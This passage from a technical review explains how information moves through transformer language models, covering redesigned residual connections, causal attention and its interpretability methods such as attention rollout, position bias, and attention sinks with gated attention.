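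Keeping every output available is resource-intensive when training is spread over many chips. The practical version adds up outputs within blocks of layers as usual and attends only to the block totals. About eight blocks preserve most of the benefit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses this version, and notes that a naive implementation of the full method would triple the memory for saved activations.

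According to the Kimi Team's scaling experiments, an ordinary model needs 1.25 times as much compute to match the block version. The team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat its ordinary counterpart on every task they evaluated, and the size of its layer outputs stayed bounded across depth.

#### DeepCrossAttention

Google Research's *Supercharging transformer residual connections*, a post from November 2026, presents the method that Heddes and colleagues published the year before. Each layer again forms a weighted combination of earlier outputs:

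$$g_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \left(b_{l,i} + \mathrm{ReLU}(q_l \cdot v_i)\right) \odot v_i$$

The vector $b_{l,i}$ contains a learned weight for each entry of $v_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The ReLU term, which replaces negative values with zero, adjusts all the entries together according to the input. Training starts with $b_{l,i}$ at one and $q_l$ at zero, which gives the plain sum. Each layer computes three such combinations, one each for its queries, keys and values. A head can therefore compute its attention weights from one layer's output and move information from another's.

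The post's claim that models reach the same quality "up to three times faster" refers to total training time. A 24-layer model that kept only the embedding and the last two outputs separate reached the ordinary model's final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in 34% of the time, even though it processed a third fewer batches per second. The tests used small models, and the advantage shrank as the models got larger. At 75 million parameters, perplexity fell from 27.9 to 26.4, but at 449 million it fell only from 17.2 to 16.8.

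Heddes and colleagues also added the parts of the method one by one in a six-layer model. The ordinary version had a perplexity of 18.96. One learned weight per earlier output reduced it to 18.67, and separate weights for each entry reduced it to 18.38. Making the weights depend on the input reduced it slightly further, to 18.33. Separate combinations for queries, keys and values brought it to 18.00. Most of the benefit in this small model therefore came from weights that don't depend on the input and from giving queries, keys and values different inputs. The Kimi Team, however, found a benefit from input-dependent weights in its larger models.

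| Design | Model compared with an ordinary counterpart | Gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections (Zhu and colleagues) | 7B | Loss 2.581 to 2.559 | 0.02% more parameters, 0.15% more arithmetic |
| mHC (Xie and colleagues) | 27B | Loss lower by 0.021 | 6.7% more training time |
| Attention over blocks (*Attention Residuals*) | Scaling series, then 48B | Equivalent to 1.25 times the compute | Under 2% more delay when generating text |
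| DeepCrossAttention (Heddes and colleagues) | 449M | Perplexity 17.2 to 16.8 | About a third fewer batches per second (24-layer test) |

The designs can't be ranked from the table because the models, data and measures of overhead differ too much. A lower loss also doesn't show that the trained model routes information better, because the new connections also change how learning signals reach the lower layers. For example, in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary 7B model had frequent loss spikes during training, while the version with hyper-connections had none.

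One experiment partly separates these explanations. Heddes and colleagues added their connections to a six-layer model that had already finished training. After 60,000 more steps, perplexity had fallen by 0.23, compared with 0.015 for the same model without them. The connections therefore help even a model that was first trained without them. Training with them from the start had lowered perplexity by 0.96, and the smaller gain from adding them later may or may not be due to the shorter training that followed.

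### Separating streams for interpretability

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) changes the residual stream to make a model easier to analyse, with some loss of performance. The residual vector is the sum of two streams. The token stream starts as the embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. Queries, keys and MLPs use the sum of both streams, but values use only the token stream. So an MLP's output can affect which tokens a head attends to, but no head can copy that output to another token.

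They also restricted how heads combine information. Their recommended version replaces the usual full matrix with a table containing one number for each pair of heads, so a researcher can read the strength of each connection directly.

The tests used six-layer models trained on school materials. The paper gives their size as 23 million parameters in one place and 29 million in another. The restricted mixing raised the loss by 2.5%, from 2.42 to 2.48, and isolating the heads completely raised it by 8%. Kerce and Fox call the comparison model a standard transformer, but it already had separate streams. In a different test, separating the streams raised the loss by about 3.5%, from 2.58 to 2.67. The recommended design therefore probably raises the loss by closer to 6% in total, although the two tests used different vocabularies and lengths of training.

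A stricter version keeps the token stream fixed at the original embedding in every layer. Attention heads can then move only information about the raw tokens, not results computed at other positions. The loss was 2.66, no worse than when attention could update the stream. This would probably not hold for tasks where one token has to pass an intermediate result to another, but such tasks may be rare in short training on simple texts.

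Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn to check that the two do different jobs. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The 36% doesn't measure the importance of token identity alone, because heads take all their values from the token stream, so removing it also cuts off most communication between tokens. The token stream also contains information from other tokens unless it is frozen.

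Isolating the heads made their roles somewhat clearer. One head attended most strongly to the correct antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48% of samples, while several heads in the comparison model did so in around 25% to 30%. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) pursues separation differently, by training the streams of an mHC model on different objectives.

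### Analysing models without a single stream

Most interpretability methods assume one residual stream, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue*. Some of these methods need only a small correction. With several streams and no mixing, Zhang and colleagues show that the input to layer $j$ is still a sum of earlier outputs $o_k$:

$$u_j = r_j^\top X_0 + \sum_{k<j} (r_j \cdot w_k)\,o_k$$

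In an ordinary transformer the number in brackets is always one, but here it scales the virtual weight between the two layers. It can change with every token, so the trained matrices alone don't determine how strongly two components are linked. In attention over layers, $\alpha_{k \to j}$ has the same role.

Direct logit attribution also works in mHC. The columns of each mixing matrix sum to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. If the model adds up its streams at the end, each component's output appears in the final vector multiplied by the sum of its write weights, whatever mixing came later. With unconstrained mixing, finding that contribution requires multiplying through all the later matrices. These calculations hold the connection weights fixed, as with the divisor in normalisation, but removing a component may change those weights.

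The logit lens is harder to adapt to full attention over layers because no running total approaches the final vector. The input to layer 20 is a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, computed for that layer alone, and layer 21 computes a new one. Decoding layer 20's input shows what that layer receives, which may not be a partly finished prediction.

Experiments that swap activations must also replace more vectors. With hyper-connections, replacing a whole row of the grid means replacing all the streams. With full attention over layers, it means replacing every stored output, because otherwise later layers can still read the originals.

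Peng and colleagues made interventions of this kind on a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this reversed. Streams 1 and 3 contained fairly similar representations but were not interchangeable. After both had been removed, restoring stream 3 reversed 82% of the change on average, while restoring stream 1 reversed only 67%.

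The experiment showed no pair in which the two streams were sufficient only together. The streams were partly redundant, with little sign of information that existed only in their combination. However, the model was weak and passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. The experiment also kept the mixing matrices from the original run, so it did not measure any effect that removing a stream would have had by changing those matrices.

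## Causal attention: how information moves from earlier tokens to later ones

The residual connection, plain or redesigned, moves information up a single column of the grid. Attention is the only step that moves it between columns. For one head, let $x_i$ be the normalised residual vector at token $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, and then

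$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The mask $m_{ij}$ is zero when token $j$ is at or before token $i$, and minus infinity otherwise. Here are some possible scores for a text of three tokens:

| Attending token | Scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | After the mask | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
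| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 1, −∞ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

For token 3, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum of 11.11 gives the weights. If the three value vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, their weighted sum is $(0.76, 0.33)$. The output matrix $W_O$ maps this vector to the full width of the model, and the result is added to the residual stream at token 3.

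The software has to apply the mask before the softmax. If it ran the softmax over all three scores first and then set the forbidden weights to zero, token 1's weight on itself would be 0.09 instead of 1. That weight depends on the scores of tokens 2 and 3, so information about later tokens would reach token 1.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues multiply the four matrices together in pairs, which removes the queries, keys and values from the equations:

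$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_{ij}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

A head's weights affect its output only through two products, the QK matrix and the OV matrix, so doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes every query and key but no score. In Llama 3.1 8B, each product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but at most 128 independent input directions affect its result because its factors are only 128 wide. Many models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so their QK matrix, unlike their OV matrix, varies with the distance between two tokens.

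*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the word "gleam" in a poem, the head attended to the line break after "dream". The QK circuit had matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit made another line break more likely by copying the earlier one, without using the rhyme.

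A QK circuit can also give higher scores to mismatches. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, another head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's weights reverse this relationship, giving the country's query and its own cities' keys a cosine similarity of −0.47.

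Separating the two circuits limits what one head can do. In a one-layer model without MLPs, the attended token and the current token together set the attention weight, but the attended token alone determines which predictions the head raises. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many such errors in trained models.

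#### Fixed and changing attention patterns

If the attention weights stay fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Doubling $x_1$ doubles token 1's contribution, and the contributions of different tokens add together.

The attention weights are not linear in these vectors. Each score is a product of two vectors, and the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights. In the three-token example, doubling $x_1$ (and ignoring normalisation) raises its score at token 3 from 2 to 4 and its weight from 0.67 to 0.94. Its contribution therefore grows 2.8 times instead of doubling. The contribution of token 2 shrinks to about a fifth of what it was, even though token 2 itself has not changed.

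Researchers often remove this complication by running the model once, recording the attention patterns, and holding them fixed while they trace what the heads move. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. But holding the patterns fixed doesn't explain why each one formed, which may be the main thing to explain.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers' earlier method treated attention patterns as fixed, so it could show only that the answer came from the first "Sally". Their new method breaks down the attention score. If each residual vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at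 the attending token and one at the attended token. In the relevant heads, much of the score came from a feature at "Sally" representing the name of an aunt or uncle.

They then removed this feature from the keys of those heads but left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The information about "Sally" was still available to the OV circuits, but the heads no longer attended to it in the same way.

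### The region a token can influence

Influence runs only upwards and to the right on the grid, so token $i$ can receive information only from tokens 1 to $i$, which *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) calls its receptive field. One attention layer can cover this whole field, but heads in the first layer can read only the embeddings of earlier tokens, which include nothing the model has computed about how those tokens relate. Heads in later layers can read the results of earlier processing, and the extra layers also increase the number of routes between two tokens.

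To count these routes, treat all the heads in a layer as one connection. At each of $L$ attention layers, a route either stays in its column or moves forward by some number of tokens, and the moves must add up to the gap $d$. The number of ways to do this is

$$N = \binom{d + L - 1}{d}$$

With three layers and a gap of two tokens, information can take six routes. In three of them, it jumps two tokens at once, at one of the three layers. In the other three, it jumps one token at each of two layers and stays at the same position in the remaining layer.

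The number of routes between two tokens grows quickly with the distance between them. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) calculate that a model with 28 layers has 28 routes from the previous token to the current one, but about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back. Their formula counts every route that the mask allows and contains no trained weights, so a route through several attention weights of 0.001 counts as much as one through weights of 0.9. Having more routes therefore doesn't mean that a distant token has more influence.

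Later columns also receive information from more tokens, but their vectors stay the same length. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* calls the resulting loss of detail over-squashing and says it is worst at the last token, whose vector is used to make the prediction. However, that vector only has to hold information relevant to the next token, not a summary of the whole text. Tokens added afterwards can attend to the earlier columns directly.

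### The cache and the generation loop

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains why the lower layers can't use the top-layer vectors of earlier tokens. During training the whole text is available, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for every token at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at the second token needed the first token's top-layer vector, the hardware would have to compute every layer for the first token before starting on the second. Processing tokens one at a time like this would lose most of the training speed advantage that transformers have over older recurrent networks.

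Generation does the same calculation in a different order:

1. The software runs the prompt through all the layers in parallel and stores the keys and values from each layer in the KV cache.
2. It picks a token from the final probabilities and looks up that token's embedding.
3. The new token goes up through the layers alone. At each layer, the software adds the token's key and value to the cache, and the token attends to everything stored for that layer.
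4. The top of the new column gives the probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats from step 2.

The cache saves time without changing the result. Qasim and colleagues had six models generate 30 tokens with and without the cache, always choosing the most probable token, and each model produced the same output both times.

Suppose that the MLP in layer 20 of a 32-layer model adds the information that the capital is Paris to the vector at "France". Heads in layers 21 to 32 can read this at any later token, but heads in layers 1 to 20 cannot, however long the text becomes. In nostalgebraist's description, late layers have access to better results than the simple ones available to early layers, but much less time to process them. No head can read what the top layer adds, because only the unembedding comes after it.

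Results from higher layers can reach lower layers only through the chosen token, which doesn't carry its own probability, the other likely tokens or the reasons for the choice. If the software always picks the most probable token, the earlier text and the weights already determine the choice, so strictly speaking the token adds no information. But it makes a high layer's result available to layer 1, and so to every layer above it. A model that writes out the steps of a calculation uses this route repeatedly.

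Some of the information that the token leaves out is still in the cache. If the upper layers at the previous position represented a close second choice, the same or higher layers at the next position can attend to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments that inserted representations of known concepts into a model's activations. In some scenarios, the models detected the insertion and named the concept. They could also, to some extent, recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text they had been given. The text alone doesn't contain enough information to make that distinction, so some of it must have come from activations at earlier tokens.

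### Why an attention weight is not an effect

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies token $j$'s value vector in the head's weighted sum for token $i$. Token $j$'s contribution to the residual stream also depends on the value vector itself, which is close to zero for attention sinks, and on the output matrix $W_O$. The effect of that contribution on the model's output depends on all the later layers.

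*Inside the LLM Word Factory* describes three attention heads that helped assemble a word from its fragments, almost entirely through the values at one position. Replacing the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns with those from another run changed almost nothing. The two runs therefore differed in the information the heads moved, which comparing their attention patterns would not have shown.

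A position's vector may also contain information from earlier tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, consistent with the preference for mismatches in the city sentences. Someone looking only at the words would have concluded that the head was attending only to an article.

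In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether giving certain tokens more attention makes a model better at using its context. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It showed signs of harming the 3-billion-parameter version, and its mixed effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

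They conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. This seems too general, because they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for its effects at 40 to 90. Applying the same push to every head could also help some heads and disrupt others. Their results do show that average attention is a poor guide to the effect of changing it.

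#### Attention rollout

Even if attention weights measured influence within one layer, one would have to combine them across layers to get back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

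$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up all the routes between two tokens, with each route weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from one token to another.

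They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the prediction. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for the top layer's raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The methods did much worse on a pretrained model for classifying film reviews. Their correlations with a different, gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

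These models had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder both methods would be biased towards the first tokens. In the three-token example, rollout gives token 1 a share of 0.33 in the vector at token 3 after one layer, and 0.97 after ten layers with the same attention pattern. At every layer, rollout moves part of the share of tokens 2 and 3 to earlier tokens, but token 1 keeps its whole share because it can attend only to itself.

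Jin and colleagues measured this in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with prompts that required looking up a fact. They replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, and recorded how much the answer's score changed. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, regardless of the prompt's content. Rollout also followed position closely, but the measured effects of replacing tokens were nearly independent of position.

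#### Alternatives to rollout

Jin and colleagues propose scoring only the best route. They use the same mixed matrices $\hat{A}_\ell$, give each connection a resistance of one divided by its weight, and find the route with the lowest total resistance. In the two-layer example, the best route from token 1 to token 3 has a resistance of 4.0, while the route through token 2 has 12.2. Because the method doesn't add up routes, a huge number of weak ones no longer helps a token.

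The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. The effects measured with two random replacements of the same token correlated at 0.59 to 0.71, so the method comes close to the limit set by noise. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token containing the answer reached the final position in a single jump. This may be typical only of prompts that already contain the answer. The method still ignores value vectors, so it could overrate a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little.

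Other methods calculate contributions more directly. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) works backwards from a prediction and keeps only the most important nodes and connections, producing a graph of the routes used for that prediction. This takes one forward pass.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead cuts connections by zeroing the attention weights on a chosen stretch of text and rescaling the remaining weights. If token 3 in the example can no longer attend to token 1, its weights for tokens 2 and 3 become 0.73 and 0.27. This intervention is limited because the keys and values of later tokens may already contain information from that stretch, and the method leaves them unchanged. It therefore measures the information the model gets directly from the stretch and can miss information that arrives through other tokens.

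*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout to analyse models that predict a number from a set of features. It specifies that "influence" means influence within the rollout calculation, not in the model's hidden states.

### Finding what makes a head attend

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for what causes a head to attend from one token to another. They search for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions in the residual stream, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions. They use the term "signal" for what the components write.

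There are infinitely many sets of directions to choose from, so they take candidates from the head's own weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts (its singular value decomposition), each pairing one direction at the attending token with one at the attended token:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

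A part of the attention score contributes a lot only if both residual vectors extend along its directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already found that a few parts usually account for most of a score. Each residual vector is a sum of component outputs, so every part can be divided further among the components that wrote to the stream.

The softmax makes this harder, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens the head can attend to. Franco and Crovella's conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replaces the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of the others. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5.

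The method consistently found small sets of directions, and removing the signals affected the models' performance. It needs only one forward pass and no comparison prompt. It also found signals that control attention sinks and what Franco and Crovella call a surprising degree of coordination across heads.

But the linear measure can be misleading. With scores of 2, 5 and −10, it gives the first token a high value of 4.5, although that token's attention weight is only 0.05. The very low third score pulls the average down, while the 5 dominates the softmax.

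*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced the linear measure with the actual softmax. Its method ranks pairs of one component and one direction by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then removes the pairs one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

They tested it on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave the bottle to", so the answer should be "Mary". The average graph of signals shrank from 639 connections to 154 for GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. Many connections in the older graphs were therefore not needed to explain the attention. Most of the remaining signals used a single direction. Removing selected signals often affected the answer too, even though it barely changed the direction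 or length of the residual vectors.

One head can use different signals to attend to the recipient's name in different sentences. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 Small marked "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head used this signal to attend to "Kelly". When the recipient's name came first, this signal would have picked out the wrong person, and the same head relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

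Such descriptions are not always available. Another language model wrote and judged them, and they picked out the right contexts better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a related approach, dividing the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

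Kamath and colleagues' experiments with "Aunt Sally" show why a cause of attention in one head may still have little effect on the output. To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, heads in later layers start attending to it instead.

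## Attention sinks and position bias: how masking and depth favour some tokens

Before training, a model's queries and keys are random, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The mask already favours early tokens, because they have more routes to the last position.

With three tokens, uniform causal attention and no residual connections, each token makes up a third of the vector at token 3 after one layer. In the second layer, the new vector at token 3 is again an equal average of all three vectors, but the vector at token 1 contains only token 1, and the vector at token 2 contains only tokens 1 and 2. The shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 therefore become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. After ten layers, token 1's share is 0.998.

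### Concentration on the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same thing happens with uneven attention, whatever the text, in a model that has only attention layers. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be token $j$'s share of the vector at token $i$ after $t$ layers. They assume that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds, which keeps every permitted attention weight above some minimum $\varepsilon$. Then, for every token after the first,

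$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \leq C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so token 1 ends up with everything. Token 1's column never takes in anything else, while every later column takes in a little more of token 1 at each layer.

Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this concentration but doesn't stop it. Some models also subtract a penalty from each attention score, equal to a slope $m$ times the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with this penalty, the combined influence peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens, where $t$ is the number of layers. With a slope of 0.5, the peak is 37 tokens back in a 24-layer model and 74 in a 48-layer one. Adding layers therefore counteracts the penalty by moving the peak towards the start of the text.

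### What the residual connection changes

Real deep models don't collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace it to the missing residual connection. Like attention rollout, they mix each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, but they let the proportions vary from layer to layer:

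$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Wu and colleagues' model has $\lambda_t = 1$, and standard attention rollout has $\lambda_t = 0.5$. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure $\lambda_t$ in each layer by comparing the lengths of the residual stream and the attention output. If the output is a tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.05.

Suppose a 24-layer model has this value throughout and attends evenly to a long text. The last token's own vector, carried straight up by the residual connection, accounts for 29% of the influence on the final vector. Routes that jump between tokens once account for 37%, spread evenly across all tokens. The remaining 34% comes from routes with two or more jumps, which favour early tokens. A token 1% of the way into the text has about five times the influence of one in the middle, and the last token has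 far more than either, so influence plotted against position forms a lopsided U.

For a model of unlimited depth, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the total amount of mixing:

$$P^{(T)}_{ij} \leq \exp\Big(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\Big)$$

As layers are added, the model still collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit, but every token keeps some share of its own vector if the sum stays finite. A constant $\lambda_t$ of 0.05 would therefore only delay the collapse, and nobody has shown that the sum would stay finite in real models if layers were added forever. But real models have limited depth, and in the 24-layer example the sum is 1.2, compared with 24 for attention alone, so the model stops long before the collapse.

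The evidence from trained models is good. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how influence varies with position in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, then compared this with the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. They measured the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the gradient, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 when the prediction left out the residual connection, 0.60 when it assumed equal mixing and 0.09 when it used the measured values. For the models with distance penalties, the prediction did not use the text's content. They also scaled the attention outputs up or down in six models, and the bias shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. Most of these tests used texts of only 256 tokens.

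#### When all token vectors become alike

An older result reaches a similar conclusion without a causal mask. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied attention layers with no residual connections or MLPs. Let $r_L$ measure how far the token vectors are from being identical after $L$ layers. Then

$$r_L \leq c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. This is much faster than ordinary averaging because the process feeds on itself. As the token vectors become more alike, so do their attention patterns, and the next layer gives the tokens even more similar mixtures.

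This is known as rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. Collapse onto the first token also makes all the vectors alike, since they then depend only on token 1. Dong and colleagues found that MLPs slow rank collapse and that normalisation doesn't prevent it. Residual connections can prevent it, because one route skips every attention layer and preserves the original differences between tokens. However, Dong and colleagues proved only that some weights avoid the collapse, not that every trained model does.

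### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention even though its content has little to do with the text. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker in a typical prompt.

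In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, but none did when the input was one token repeated. Repeating a token gives every position the same vector in this model, so the first one doesn't stand out.

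The sink forms in the residual stream as well as in the heads. In Llama 3 8B, a few entries of the first token's vector become enormous from about the second layer, which researchers call massive activations. These entries dominate the vector after normalisation and give the first token a key that points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The first token's value vector is unusually short.

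When Gu and colleagues trained small models for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The mask was there from the start, so it can't be the whole cause, but it does seem to influence where sinks form. They appear on the first token of the whole text even when attention has a limited window, and on all the opening tokens when those tokens can attend to one another. Wu and colleagues point out that their theory predicts influence will concentrate in the same places. But a sink with a short value vector reduces the first token's influence.

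Training can also move the sink. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token that always came second during training became the sink, but one placed about 16 tokens in did not.

#### A way to do nothing, or protection against mixing

One explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to attend somewhere. Attending to a token with a short value vector adds the least to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector. Gu and colleagues tested the softmax's role by training models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention weights, which are computed separately and don't have to sum to one, and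 found no sinks.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks serve a broader purpose by keeping many heads inactive, which protects against the excessive mixing that makes token vectors alike. They predict more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In small models trained on the same total amount of text, sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and common with much longer ones.

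They also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the beginning marker. This fits their theory, but removing the marker can also disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra spreading in Gemma came from the missing sink and how much from the unfamiliar input.

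The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. They differ on whether sinks arise because individual heads need a way to do nothing or because the network as a whole needs less mixing.

#### What gated attention changes

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads an explicit off switch. They multiplied each entry of a head's output $Y$ by a number between zero and one, calculated from the current token's vector $X$:

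$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On head outputs | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

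Sinks nearly disappeared when a gate let heads switch themselves off, and remained when the gate couldn't close. A gate on the values was less effective, probably because it depends on the token being attended to, so it can't switch a head off for only one attending token. It still removed most of the massive activations, so sinks can exist without them.

These results support the off-switch explanation, although closed gates also reduce mixing. They are evidence against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ordinary one 79.5. After both were adapted to longer texts without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7.

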